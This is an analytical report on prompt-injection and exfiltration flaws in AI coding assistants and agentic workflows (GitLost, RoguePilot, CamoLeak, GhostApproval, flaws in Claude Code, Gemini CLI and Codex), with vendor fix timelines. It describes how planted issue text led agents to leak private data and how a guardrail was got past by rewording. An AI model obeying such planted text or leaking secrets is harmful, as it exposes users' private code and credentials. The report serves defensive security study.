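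Schema downloads are a good example of the old features that Marzouk said an agent can trigger. Orca's researcher had worked with Marzouk on an earlier flaw in Cursor that also let data out through schema downloads. Cursor's maker had responded by turning the downloads off by default, but they were still on in Codespaces.

Copilot could reach less here than in CamoLeak, because the token did not give access to all of the victim's private projects. But the attacker could use the token to change the repository's code, possibly harming everyone who used the software.

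The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had patched the flaw, and Orca praises GitHub's quick response. None of these accounts describes what GitHub or Microsoft changed. Changing the automatic prompt, the handling of links or the schema downloads would have been enough to stop the demonstrated attack, so the other two may be unchanged. Orca recommends changing all three, and giving tokens less access and a shorter lifetime.

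### GitLost: a public comment as the way out

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, can run with no user present. A team describes a job in ordinary language, and an agent based on Claude or Copilot carries it out whenever a certain event occurs, such as someone being assigned an issue.

*GitLost* (Levi, 6 July 2026) describes the security company Noma's test of a workflow in which an AI agent read the title and body of an issue and replied with a comment. The agent could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. An outsider could write an issue that led the agent to copy private material into its public reply. The attacker needed no access to the organisation, and no employee had to approve the comment.

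According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the test exposed the README file, or introductory page, of one private repository. The leak was small, but the agent had permission to read much more.

GitHub had a guardrail that was supposed to make the model refuse such requests. Levi got past it by trying different wordings.

It is debatable how much of this was GitHub's fault. Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in Agentic Workflows, whereas Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* blames excessive permissions combined with a weak guardrail. GitHub says it built the product with isolation, constrained outputs and detailed logging. It also advises teams to grant as few permissions as possible, limit the agent's access to secrets, and pass sensitive changes through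 separate jobs. The tested workflow did not follow the first recommendation. Levi does not show that organisation-wide access is the default, or how many organisations have allowed it.

Expert Insights' account is therefore more convincing about the permissions. But GitHub is responsible for the guardrail, and limiting an agent's output doesn't help much when it is still allowed to post public comments.

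The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported in July that there was no fix in code. Noma had proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it and did not respond to The Register's questions. No later fix is known.

Noma's researchers reportedly believe that code cannot fix the flaw. Code probably cannot fix the model's tendency to follow planted instructions, but GitHub could still restrict the workflow. Its software converts each plain-language workflow into a configuration file before running it. At that stage, GitHub could reject, or at least flag, any workflow that accepts text from strangers, reads private repositories and posts in public. Some teams have good reasons for this combination, such as answering users' questions from internal documentation, but they would then have to choose it knowingly.

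### What the vendors repaired

| Case | What outsiders could write | What the assistant could reach | How data left | Known repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab Duo | Issues, merge requests, comments, commit messages, code | Everything the user could see | Image address | Blocked images and forms that point outside gitlab.com |
| CamoLeak | Pull request description | The user's private repositories | Choice of images on GitHub's own proxy | Turned off images in Copilot Chat |
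| RoguePilot | Issue and pull request | Access token for one repository | Automatic schema download | Patched, without public details |
| GitLost | Issue | Private repositories across the organisation, in the tested workflow | Public comment | None known |

In the first two cases, GitLab and GitHub blocked the route by which data could leave. They may also have worked on the model, but neither is known to have reduced the assistant's access to private projects. Doing so would have inconvenienced users far more than losing images in a chat panel.

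Blocking the route by which data leaks becomes harder as assistants turn into agents. Images were incidental to the purpose of Duo and Copilot Chat, but the workflow in GitLost existed to post replies, so GitHub could not block that route without removing the feature. The attempt to make the model refuse had already failed, so restricting access is the safest option left. GitLab has taken this approach with Duo by giving automated jobs narrower access than it gives its chat agents.

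### Agents in build systems

Agentic Workflows run on GitHub Actions, which many projects already used to build, test and publish their software automatically. A job that publishes software needs a password or token. An attacker who steals it may be able to send a malicious version to the project's users, which is known as a supply chain attack.

Teams now also use agents in these jobs, for example to sort new issues or review code. Usually nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, so someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do.

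*Copilot or Coconspirator*, by the researcher adnanthekhan, describes a chain of bugs in GitHub's own Copilot agent that could let attackers steal a repository's secrets. The chain was complex but easy to trigger. The article also argues that agents in build systems give attackers new ways to gain privileges, especially where developers depend heavily on automation.

The broadest evidence comes from three purpose-built AI tools that teams can attach to the same code host: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Elad Meged of Novee Security disclosed flaws in all three in late July 2026 and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) lists stolen credentials, remote code execution and supply chain attacks among the possible results.

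Meged found that each product marked something as safe at one stage, and a later component then relied on that judgment for something more dangerous. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, explains how this happened in each case.

Anthropic's GitHub Action, the add-on that runs Claude Code in these jobs, put commands through 23 checks for command injection. The checks treated one git option as harmless text, but git interpreted it as the location of a program to run, so an attacker could run code of their choice. pgAdmin had a similar flaw because it checked queries with a different parser from PostgreSQL's.

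Anthropic then removed the agent's ability to run shell commands. Meged still got secrets out, using read commands that the product approved automatically. After another patch, Meged did it again through the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anyone can see these counters, so the agent can send information out through its choice of which files to download, which is the same principle CamoLeak used.

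Google removed secrets from the environment of programs that its Gemini CLI agent started. Those programs could still read the secrets from the agent's own process, through a part of the operating system that exposes information about running programs. Google gave this flaw the maximum severity of 10 and redesigned the agent's trust model.

A job ran Codex twice in the same workspace, and the second run had more privileges than the first. An attacker could use the first run to write to an agent instruction file, which the second run trusted. This resembles the flaw in VS Code that let Copilot change its own settings, except that here one run could change the instructions for a run with more privileges. OpenAI separated the two runs into isolated jobs.

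Witts reports that the vendors have patched all of these flaws. Anthropic needed three attempts, because it closed one route at a time while the agent still had both the secrets and a way to affect the outside world.

### Faults in the product and faults in the configuration

Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own repository with the default configuration. Witts concludes, fairly, that the vendors could not blame users for setting the products up badly. But a vendor can also make a mistake in its own workflow, which is different from a fault in the agent. The repairs give some indication of where each fault lay, since Anthropic and Google changed how their agents worked, whereas OpenAI reorganised a workflow. A team that had built its own two-stage workflow around Codex might have had to make the same change itself.

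GMO Flatt Security found both kinds of problem around Claude Code's GitHub Action. In one mode, the software checked that a request came from an ordinary user account, but agent mode lacked this check, so an attacker could get around the restriction on who could start a job. This was a fault in the product that users could not have been expected to know about.

To show the possible damage, the researchers used a workflow from Anthropic's Claude Code repository that sorted incoming issues. The workflow put information from the issue into the agent's prompt and gave the job a GitHub access token. This design was risky even apart from the missing check, because such a workflow is meant to read what strangers write. The harm an attacker could do in a given project would depend on what the token allowed and which tools the agent had.

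Anthropic's own workflow is an obvious model for other teams, though it is unclear how many copied it. If Anthropic adds a missing check to its software, projects that follow the current release line will normally receive it without doing anything. But a workflow is a file in each team's own repository, so if Anthropic corrects the original, each team that copied it still has to notice and update its own version.

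Meged advises teams to "read the defaults, not the documentation", and to trace what each label such as "safe" or "read-only" allows later in the process. That would help a team find a token with too much access in a workflow it had copied. But it is a lot to ask of most users when the fault is inside the product, as with the git option that passed all 23 of Anthropic's checks.

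## Which design mistakes recur?

Most of the well-documented flaws in assistants added to existing tools result from six design mistakes. One is that the model follows instructions in text that outsiders wrote. The other five are in the software around the model, where vendors can correct them.

### Ten cases compared

The table below compares ten cases. In each, the assistant works in an editor, database client, chat platform or code host, the attack starts when outsiders' text reaches the model, and the finder or vendor has publicly explained the attack. The table leaves out Microsoft advisories that give little more than a weakness class. It also leaves out the EMBRACE flaws in VS Code and Copilot, which were faults in a browser, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into an office suite. A flaw and any incomplete fixes that followed it count as one case.

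A case gets a "yes" if correcting that mistake alone could have stopped the attack, or at least one of the routes it used. The columns have these meanings:

- Excess access: the assistant could read or change things that the user's request did not call for.
- Old feature, new reach: the attack used a feature or rule of the host tool that was acceptable when only people relied on it.
- Misplaced check: a limit depended on the model's judgement, or on software that interpreted a command, path or address differently from the component that acted on it.
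- Bad approval: the user saw the wrong information, or saw a change only after it had taken effect.
- Open exit: an image or link in the displayed answer could carry data out.

| Case | Excess access | Old feature, new reach | Misplaced check | Bad approval | Open exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in VS Code: web tools that could leak a token | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Copilot in VS Code: edits to its own settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
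| Copilot in JetBrains editors: commands added to approved ones (December 2025) | Unclear | – | Yes | – | – |
| Amazon Q Developer: links out of the project (GhostApproval) | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| pgAdmin: escape from the read-only limit | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Slack AI: private key in a link | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| GitLab Duo: private code in an image address | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
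| Copilot Chat on GitHub: data in a choice of images (CamoLeak) | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Copilot in Codespaces: a stranger's issue as the prompt (RoguePilot) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows: private text in a public comment (GitLost) | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The table has no column for treating outsiders' text as instructions because all ten cases involve that mistake by definition. The counts for the other mistakes are small and depend on judgement. Six of the ten cases come from Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, so the totals may partly reflect one company's practices.

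Vendors' most common mistake is giving the assistant too much access, usually by granting it the user's own permissions. Slack AI is the exception, because the victim had asked for the key that the attacker stole, and any sensible rule would have given the assistant access to it. Limiting access to what the request requires therefore protects well against theft of unrelated data, but not against theft of the data the user asked about.

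The table probably understates the problem of open exits. Microsoft 365 Copilot had this fault in EchoLeak, in SearchLeak a year later, and again in one of the ReLeak flaws.

Nine of the ten cases have at least two marks, so the vendor could have stopped the attack in more than one way. This helps a vendor that needs a fix quickly, but a fix can stop the attack and still leave most of the faulty design in place, as GitHub's fix for CamoLeak appears to have done.

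### Old errors in new places

Most of the misplaced checks repeat errors that programmers knew about long before language models. The JetBrains plug-in allowed command injection, Amazon Q and Codespaces followed symbolic links, and pgAdmin counted commands with a different parser from the one the database uses. Wiz points to earlier link-following flaws in package managers and container software.

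Another old error is to act before a check has finished. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog.

These errors have known fixes. Experienced companies may have missed them because file paths and commands used to come mainly from the developer, whereas now a model may write them after reading a stranger's text. Wiz suggests another reason, which is that vendors are rushing to release these tools "to capture a hot market". Both explanations are plausible, but there isn't much evidence for either.

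Users' complaints also suggest that many faults are in the software around the model. Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Impossible to hide secret*, studied Reddit posts about AI coding tools from January 2023 to March 2026. They used a language model to pick out 3,801 posts that might concern security or privacy, then read them all and kept 446. They sorted the problems into ten categories and attributed seven to the system around the model, two to the model and one to both.

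In a typical complaint about file access, the editor carried out an action the model proposed without enforcing a restriction the developer had set. The researchers reproduced one such failure, in which Copilot read a file of private keys and tried to change it, although the settings were supposed to block access to the file.

The seven-in-ten figure is a share of categories, not incidents, and Akhond and colleagues treat most of the posts as developer reports, not confirmed vulnerabilities. Few of the posts involve an attacker. Of the 297 posts about security, 28.3% described an assistant deleting files or other work, and only 2.7% concerned prompt injection. An unenforced limit is therefore dangerous even without an attacker, because the model can cause the same damage by mistake.

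### Why prompt injection is harder to repair than SQL injection

The one new error is that the model cannot separate instructions from data. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre accepts that this looks like SQL injection. It also resembles cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's text as code, and some attacks on computer memory. In all of these, data from an attacker ends up running as instructions.

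Older injection flaws can be fully fixed because the underlying technology distinguishes instructions from data. Parameterised queries rely on that distinction in databases, and some ARM processors tag memory by purpose and enforce the difference. Engineers can't enforce this distinction in a language model because the model doesn't make it.

David C thinks developers should stop treating prompt injection as a kind of code injection. An ordinary confused deputy is a program with a mistake that a programmer can correct. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that developers can make an attack less likely or less harmful but cannot rule it out.

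Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of break-ins then led to safer defaults, and David C says the flaw is now rare in websites. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software in much the same way, but this time the resulting flaws may never be fully fixed.

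Even this comparison seems a little optimistic, because developers sometimes forget to use a complete fix that already exists. Anthropic's PostgreSQL connector and several other recent database connectors let an attacker add a second command to a permitted one, although a prepared statement would have prevented it.

Some researchers have tried to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model itself. Maloyan and Namiot describe StruQ, which gives the model a separate channel for each and reduced the attack success rate to below 2%. Another method, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer legitimate instructions and cut the rate from 96% to 2%. These results are the best reply to David C, because they show that training and input design can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks.

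StruQ and SecAlign still fall short of a parameterised query, which blocks every injection attempt, and an attacker may do better after studying the defence. Maloyan and Namiot report that attackers who adapted to six detection systems got past them 78% to 93% of the time, although earlier tests had put the rates below 12%. StruQ and SecAlign were not among the six, so this doesn't show that they would fail too. The review also deserves some caution because it gives the number of defences as 18 in its abstract and 12 in its introduction.

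Even a model that could perfectly tell its user's instructions from an outsider's text would not stop every attack. In Wiz's scenario for GhostApproval, the user asks the assistant to set up a project by following the project's own documentation, and so tells the model to treat an outsider's text as instructions. The model would still have to decide which of those instructions were reasonable, so the software around it would still need limits.

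### Do purpose-built tools avoid these mistakes?

If retrofitting were the main cause, tools designed around an agent should avoid most of these mistakes. The studies that tested both groups found no such difference:

- IDEsaster found flaws in four assistants that plug into editors, and in four complete editors, three of them purpose-built forks.
- GhostApproval affected two add-ons and four purpose-built tools.
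- EMBRACE affected the browsers in VS Code and Copilot, and those in three purpose-built tools.

The Information reported another shared problem under the headline *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot*.

These results show that the mistakes can occur without retrofitting. They can't show whether retrofitting makes the mistakes more common, because every product named in the three studies had a flaw. To detect a difference, a study would need to find some products without flaws or measure how badly each one failed.

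Maloyan and Namiot rate Cursor's vulnerability to prompt injection as critical, Copilot's and Codex CLI's as high, Gemini CLI's as medium and Claude Code's as low. Copilot, the only one of the five added to existing tools, ranks near the middle, but one product can't represent all such assistants. The review also drew on other people's studies without repeating their experiments.

Akhond and colleagues count Copilot among tools designed "from the ground up" to work with language models, so they did not set out to compare such tools with existing ones that added AI later in their Reddit study. Cursor appears in 130 of the study's posts, Copilot in 31 and VS Code in 16, but they warn that these counts reflect what people discuss, not how often products fail. VS Code's AI features come through extensions, so users may blame the extension instead of the editor.

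Purpose-built tools have also failed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for working attacks, demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets in the coding-agent category: Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. One bug in how Codex handled input earned $40,000. None of the targets was a retrofit, so the contest shows only that designing a product around an agent does not make it secure.

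Bad approvals are, if anything, better documented in purpose-built tools. GhostApproval found misleading prompts in three of them, and Tenable lists a 2025 flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54136, in which the editor did not verify changes to its configuration. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a fault much like the one in Claude Code. Cursor first closed the bug report, partly because the user had to open an attacker's project, but later fixed the fault.

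### An old error in Cursor

The security company Mindgard found a flaw in how Cursor searched for the Git program on Windows. When a user opened a project, Cursor looked in several places, including the project folder. If the folder contained a malicious program under Git's name, Cursor ran it without asking the user or involving the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) classifies the flaw as an untrusted search path and rates its severity 8.8 under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

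According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, the company reported the flaw on 15 December 2025 and got no reply until mid-January, when Cursor's security chief explained that an automated process had failed. HackerOne, which handles Cursor's bug reports, closed the report as out of scope, then reopened it after reproducing the flaw. Mindgard asked for updates from February onwards but got no substantive answer. It published full details on 14 July 2026, about seven months after its report, arguing that users could not otherwise protect themselves.

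Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* explains that the company considered the report out of scope because customers are responsible for deciding which projects to open. Cursor pointed out that the flaw affected only Windows and required a project that already contained the malicious file, and it recommended Workspace Trust for anyone working with untrusted projects. It accepted responsibility for failing to keep Mindgard informed.

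Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* replies that people can take responsibility only for decisions they know they are making. Developers open unfamiliar projects to find out whether they are safe, and do not expect opening one to run anything. According to Cursor's documentation, Workspace Trust was off by default. Mindgard also names five earlier Git tools whose makers had fixed variations of the same error by having the tools look for Git in a fixed, trusted location.

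Mindgard has the stronger case here, although it sells security testing for AI products and its tone is heated. Cursor's own fix supports Mindgard's argument. In August 2026, Cursor announced that the editor now finds Git at a verified location and never looks for it in the open folder, and it recommends version 3.13.25 or later.

The date of the repair is less certain. In the Cursor forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer cites press reports that Cursor addressed the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Mindgard wrote that the flaw was still in the latest version it had tested, but the last test it gives a date for was on 30 April, so both accounts may be true.

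Mindgard traced the fault to Cursor's own code for finding Git, so it is hard to blame on the older editor Cursor was built from. Developers of a purpose-built tool can still make ordinary mistakes in the basic functions every editor needs.

### What retrofitting adds

The next table divides the old features into two groups, because only one of them appears to be specific to retrofits.

| Mistake | Example in a retrofit | Example in a purpose-built tool |
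|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' text treated as instructions | All ten cases above | Cursor, when connected to a Supabase database |
| Excess access | pgAdmin's use of the user's database role | The same Cursor setup |
| Misplaced check | pgAdmin's separate parser | Claude Code's 23 checks on commands |
| Bad approval | Amazon Q's undo button | Claude Code's prompt naming a link |
| Open exit in an answer | GitLab Duo | ChatGPT |
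| Old features of an editor or Git | Copilot's access to VS Code's settings | Cursor's automatic schema downloads |
| Old sharing rules and services of a hosted platform | Slack's search, GitHub's image proxy | None known |

A fork inherits old editor features, so they are not specific to retrofits. Even a tool without an editor usually depends on Git, which has many features that an agent can trigger. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* describes one such case, CVE-2026-26268. Git hooks are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, and a malicious project could use them to run code on a Cursor user's computer.

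The mistake in the last row is the one most likely to come from retrofitting itself. Slack and GitHub had good reasons for those decisions, and each built a large service around them before adding an assistant. A new coding tool has no comparable collection of other people's messages and no trusted service that fetches images for strangers.

The distinction between retrofitted assistants and purpose-built agents is not absolute, because a purpose-built agent can connect to the same platforms. Researchers used GitHub's official MCP server to make an outside agent reveal private information, much as the CamoLeak attack did with GitHub's own assistant. Such an agent has the user's access to the platform, but its maker does not control the platform's rules. The vendor of a retrofitted assistant controls both the assistant and the platform, so it is better placed to correct the fault.

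The makers of a fork must keep copying security updates from the original editor, and they can fall behind. BeyondMachines reports that in October 2025 the security company Ox Security tested an attack on a known flaw in Chromium, the browser engine inside VS Code and its forks. The attack failed on the current version of VS Code, which updates Chromium regularly, but worked on the latest versions of two forks, Cursor and Windsurf.

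An established host tool can also have useful protections. VS Code asks users whether they trust a new folder, but Cursor left this prompt off by default. Maloyan and Namiot report that Copilot's extensions run in a sandbox and go through a marketplace review, but they found neither protection for add-ons to Cursor or Codex. An older product gives its assistant more features that an attacker might misuse, but sometimes also better defences than a new company has had time to build.

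## How long did fixes take, and what were users told?

Makers of older products also have long practice in receiving vulnerability reports and releasing repairs. How much this helps the users of their AI assistants depends on three intervals:

- report to fix, which starts when a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw and ends when the vendor releases a repair;
- fix to publication, which ends when the vendor or the researcher describes the flaw in public;
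- publication to installation, which ends when users are running the repaired version.

The vendor largely controls how long a fix takes, and usually agrees on a publication date with the researcher. After publication anyone can read about the flaw, so users who haven't yet installed the fix are at greater risk. A server-side fix avoids that problem because everyone gets it at once. If a researcher publishes before a fix exists, users learn about a flaw that they can't remove by updating.

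### The dated cases

The table covers repaired flaws in retrofitted assistants. "None named" means that the published accounts of the flaw give no CVE.

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Days | CVE | Type of fix | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | 14 August 2024 | 20 August 2024 | 6 | None named | Server-side | Announcement on 21 August, without details of the repair |
| GitLab Duo | 12 February 2025 | By 22 May 2025 | At most 99 | None named | Change to how GitLab displays answers | Public code change; no announcement known |
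| Copilot in VS Code: edits to its own settings | 29 June 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 44 | CVE-2025-53773 | Software update | Advisory that left out VS Code |
| Copilot Chat on GitHub (CamoLeak) | Missing; found in June 2025 | 14 August 2025 | 45 to 74, if reported in June | None named | Server-side | No announcement known |
| Eleven later flaws in Copilot and Microsoft's editors | Missing | November 2025 to August 2026 | Unknown | One each | Software updates | Advisories, some with little detail |
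| Copilot in Codespaces (RoguePilot) | Missing | By February 2026 | Unknown | None named | Not disclosed | No announcement known |
| Amazon Q Developer (GhostApproval) | 5 March 2026 | 27 May 2026 | 83 | CVE-2026-12958 | Automatic update | Security bulletin with instructions |
| pgAdmin, first repair | Missing | 18 June 2026 | Unknown | CVE-2026-12045 | Software update | Release notes and CVE entry |
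| pgAdmin, second repair | Missing | 30 July 2026 | Unknown | CVE-2026-17351 | Software update | Release notes that called the first repair incomplete |

Only three cases have exact dates for both the report and the fix. Those fixes took a median of 44 days, with a range of 6 to 83 days. If GitHub received the CamoLeak report in June 2025, adding that case and GitLab Duo puts the median between 44 and 74 days.

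Microsoft took 44 days to fix the problem after Johann Rehberger reported it, but the company already knew of it by then. The fix took about 11 weeks counting from a GitHub researcher's tests in late May. Slack took six days, but it spent five of them assessing the report and then rejected it. PromptArmor had told Slack on the second day that it intended to publish. Slack released the patch the day PromptArmor published, which shows how fast a vendor can change its own servers once it decides to.

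No report date is public for 15 of the 19 flaws in the table, mainly because Microsoft's advisories give the date the company released a fix but not the date it first heard of the flaw. The table omits the false address in Copilot's browser, which GitHub fixed on 13 October 2026, because GitHub found that flaw itself.

The next table lists flaws with no known fix. Copilot CLI is a borderline case because it is a separate terminal program rather than a feature of an older one.

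| Product | First contact with the vendor | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat (Tenable's report) | 9 July 2025 | The vendor will not release a fix |
| Augment (GhostApproval) | 12 February 2026 | Acknowledged; no fix by 8 July 2026, after 146 days |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows (GitLost) | Missing | No fix known since publication in July 2026 |
| VS Code's embedded browser (EMBRACE) | Missing | Microsoft declined the report; no fix by 29 October 2026 |
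| GitHub Copilot's add-ons (Plugin4Shell) | June 2026 | No fix reported by 17 September 2026 |
| Copilot CLI (two reports) | Missing | GitHub declined both |

The median leaves these cases out, so it measures only how long vendors take when they agree a fix is needed. Reaching the right person can also take time. Tenable asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025, heard nothing, and got a reply six days later when it tried again through the bug-reporting service HackerOne.

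### The same flaw reported to six vendors

The best evidence on vendors' speed is the GhostApproval timeline. Wiz reported much the same flaw, an assistant following a link out of the project, to six vendors within about three weeks. Who reported the flaw, when, and how hard it was to understand therefore explain little of the difference between the vendors' responses.

AWS received the report on 5 March 2026, acknowledged it the next day and deployed the fix on 27 May, 83 days after receiving the report. Google took 85 days, from 26 February to 22 May. Cursor took 98, from 27 February to 5 June.

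Writing the missing check probably took little of that time. The three companies may have spent the rest deciding whether the report was valid, testing the change and waiting for a release, but none has explained how it spent the time.

AWS, the only one of the three vendors that had added its assistant to an existing tool, was slightly faster than the others to fix the problem. Three products are too few to show that retrofitted assistants get fixed faster, but there is no evidence here that building on an older tool slows a vendor down.

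The other vendors' responses varied far more. Anthropic replied within a day and closed the report as outside its threat model. Augment took 12 days to acknowledge the first of its two reports and had released no fix when Wiz published. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took 113 days to confirm that it had received the report. For users, whether a vendor acted at all mattered much more than the 15-day difference between AWS and Cursor.

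Wiz published the details on 8 July, 42 days after AWS's fix and 33 days after Cursor's, so users of those products had several weeks to update first. Users of Augment and Windsurf had no update to install, but they could at least stop opening unfamiliar projects with the assistant turned on. By publication, Wiz had waited 128 days for Cognition and longer for Augment. Researchers commonly give vendors 90 days.

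### How this compares with other software

*SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), provides two baselines for fix times. The first comes from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports vulnerabilities to many vendors and gives each 120 days to fix them. Across 1,417 sampled advisories, the yearly median time for vendors to release a fix ranged from 96 to 119 days between 2016 and 2026. The second comes from Chrome, where Google fixed vulnerabilities reported by outsiders in a median of 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026.

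The median fix time for retrofits, 44 days, is similar to Chrome's and less than half the Zero Day Initiative's in most years. AWS's 83 days was also shorter than the Zero Day Initiative's yearly medians, but about twice as long as Chrome usually takes. On these figures, vendors of AI assistants look neither unusually slow nor faster than a well-run software team.

But three cases allow only a rough comparison. If they were a random sample of all such repairs, each would have an even chance of falling above or below the true median, and all three would fall on the same side one time in four (2 × ½³). The range from 6 to 83 days would then have only a 75% chance of containing the true median, and it is too wide to distinguish Chrome from many slower vendors.

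The sample isn't random either. Researchers choose which products to test and which timelines to publish, and they may write about a flaw because of how the vendor handled the report. Quick, uneventful fixes may never be published, which would make the median too high, but the median also excludes flaws that vendors never fix, which makes it too low. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

The types of report also differ. The retrofit cases mostly came from security companies that had prepared a working demonstration and contacted the vendor directly. Lbath and colleagues found that programmes sending carefully selected reports to outside maintainers got 58% to 94% of them fixed, while programmes sending reports in bulk got 5% to 26% fixed. They caution that the programmes also differ in their targets and in how serious the flaws were. Still, the researchers in the retrofit cases used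 an approach that tends to get flaws fixed, so an anonymous reporter with a less polished account might wait longer.

Vendors are also receiving far more reports than before. The number of new CVE records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, but Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time to fix. The latest quarter of Zero Day Initiative data has the highest median time to fix in the series, 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. If this is the start of a slowdown, the faster repairs of 2024 and 2025 will be a poor guide to how long users of AI assistants will wait for fixes.

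### From a released fix to an installed one

Nobody seems to have published figures on how quickly users install security fixes for assistants added to existing developer tools. Lbath and colleagues cite studies of other software, which found that silent automatic updates reached half of a large group of vulnerable computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. In large organisations, a software patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of employees' machines.

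If Amazon Q's users updated at the silent rate, more than half of them had the fix when Wiz described the flaw 42 days later. The share may well be higher, because AWS says reloading the editor triggers the update. AWS also told customers which version contained the fix and what to do if their network blocks automatic updates. That is most of what an administrator needs, and few of the other notices included nearly as much.

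pgAdmin's users had a harder time. The project released its first repair and disclosed the flaw together, so nobody could install the fix before the public knew about the problem. Its second repair came 42 days later. At the rate for manual updates, about half of pgAdmin's users would only just have installed the first repair when they learned that they needed another.

Disclosing a flaw when the fix comes out is nevertheless reasonable for open-source software. Anyone can compare the old and new code, and Lbath and colleagues report demonstrations in which AI models built working attacks from public fixes within hours. Keeping the flaw secret would do little to delay a capable attacker and would give users less reason to update quickly.

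Warnings about open-source packages can also arrive late. GitHub's Dependabot tool alerts projects that depend on a vulnerable package, but only after GitHub has reviewed the advisory. In recent months, GitHub reviewed advisories about 19 to 22 days after publication on average, down from 35 days between July 2022 and August 2025 (Segal, Segal and colleagues, *Agents on the Patch Path*, 2026). An attacker who reads new advisories still has a head start of about three weeks over a developer who waits for the alert. The delay matters particularly for database connectors, many of which are open-source packages. An alert is little help, though, if there is no repaired package to install, as happened with Anthropic's PostgreSQL connector.

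### Fixes on the vendor's own servers

Slack and GitHub fixed the flaws in Slack AI and Copilot Chat on their own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This is an advantage over pgAdmin, which needed two rounds of updates. However, a vendor that doesn't need customers to do anything can also easily tell them very little.

Customers may need to know about a flaw even after it is fixed. An attacker who used the CamoLeak flaw before August 2025 might have obtained passwords from private projects, and would still have had them after GitHub fixed the flaw by turning off images. A customer who knew about the flaw could have replaced those passwords and looked for suspicious pull requests. GitHub told the researcher about the fix on 14 August, but press coverage began on 8 October, 55 days later.

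The usual reason for holding back details is to give people time to update. That reason doesn't apply to a server-side fix, which protects everyone at once. A vendor might want a few days to confirm that the fix works or to look for similar flaws elsewhere. A delay of seven or eight weeks is hard to justify on those grounds, although the researcher, rather than GitHub, may have chosen the publication date.

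Slack did tell its customers one day after the patch, though without explaining the repair.

### Who assigns a CVE

Large organisations often rely on CVEs to find out which of their programs have known security flaws. Scanning software compares the program versions on employees' computers with published CVE records. A flaw without a CVE may never appear in the results, even if the vendor has fixed it and a researcher has written about it.

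Vendors don't agree on when to assign a CVE. For GhostApproval, AWS and Cursor each assigned one, Google was still considering whether to assign one six weeks after its fix, and Anthropic did not regard the behaviour as a vulnerability. AWS assigned its CVE on 23 June, 27 days after deploying the fix. CVEs are therefore a poor way to compare the safety of two products, because the more open vendor will appear to have more flaws.

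Vendors are also inconsistent about assigning CVEs to flaws in hosted assistants. Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak, a flaw that let Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through an image URL, even though it fixed the flaw on its own servers. GitLab Duo and Copilot Chat on GitHub also leaked data through images, but Legit Security named no CVE for either in its accounts of the flaws. Microsoft owns GitHub, so two parts of the same company seem to have followed different practices. A CVE is less useful for a hosted service because scanners can't check the service's version, but it would still give customers a permanent record they could find.

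By BeyondMachines' figures, at least seven of the more than 30 IDEsaster flaws had no CVE of their own at publication. Some vendors may have added CVEs later, and some may have had good reasons to reject a report, but an organisation that tracked only CVEs would have missed those flaws at the time.

A vendor can also assign a CVE after releasing patches. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that Anthropic released several patches for Claude Code's GitHub Action before it assigned CVE-2026-54316. A team that waited for a CVE before updating would have kept running faulty versions until then.

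### Plugin4Shell: four vendors and no advisory

Responses to a flaw called Plugin4Shell varied even more. The security company AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (17 September 2026) explains that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not check that a downloaded add-on was the version a marketplace had approved.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June, but the exact dates of its reports are missing. The responses were as follows:

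| Product | Response | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes did not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified it on 12 August | The list of changes mentioned the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by 17 September | No advisory |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch the product | No advisory |

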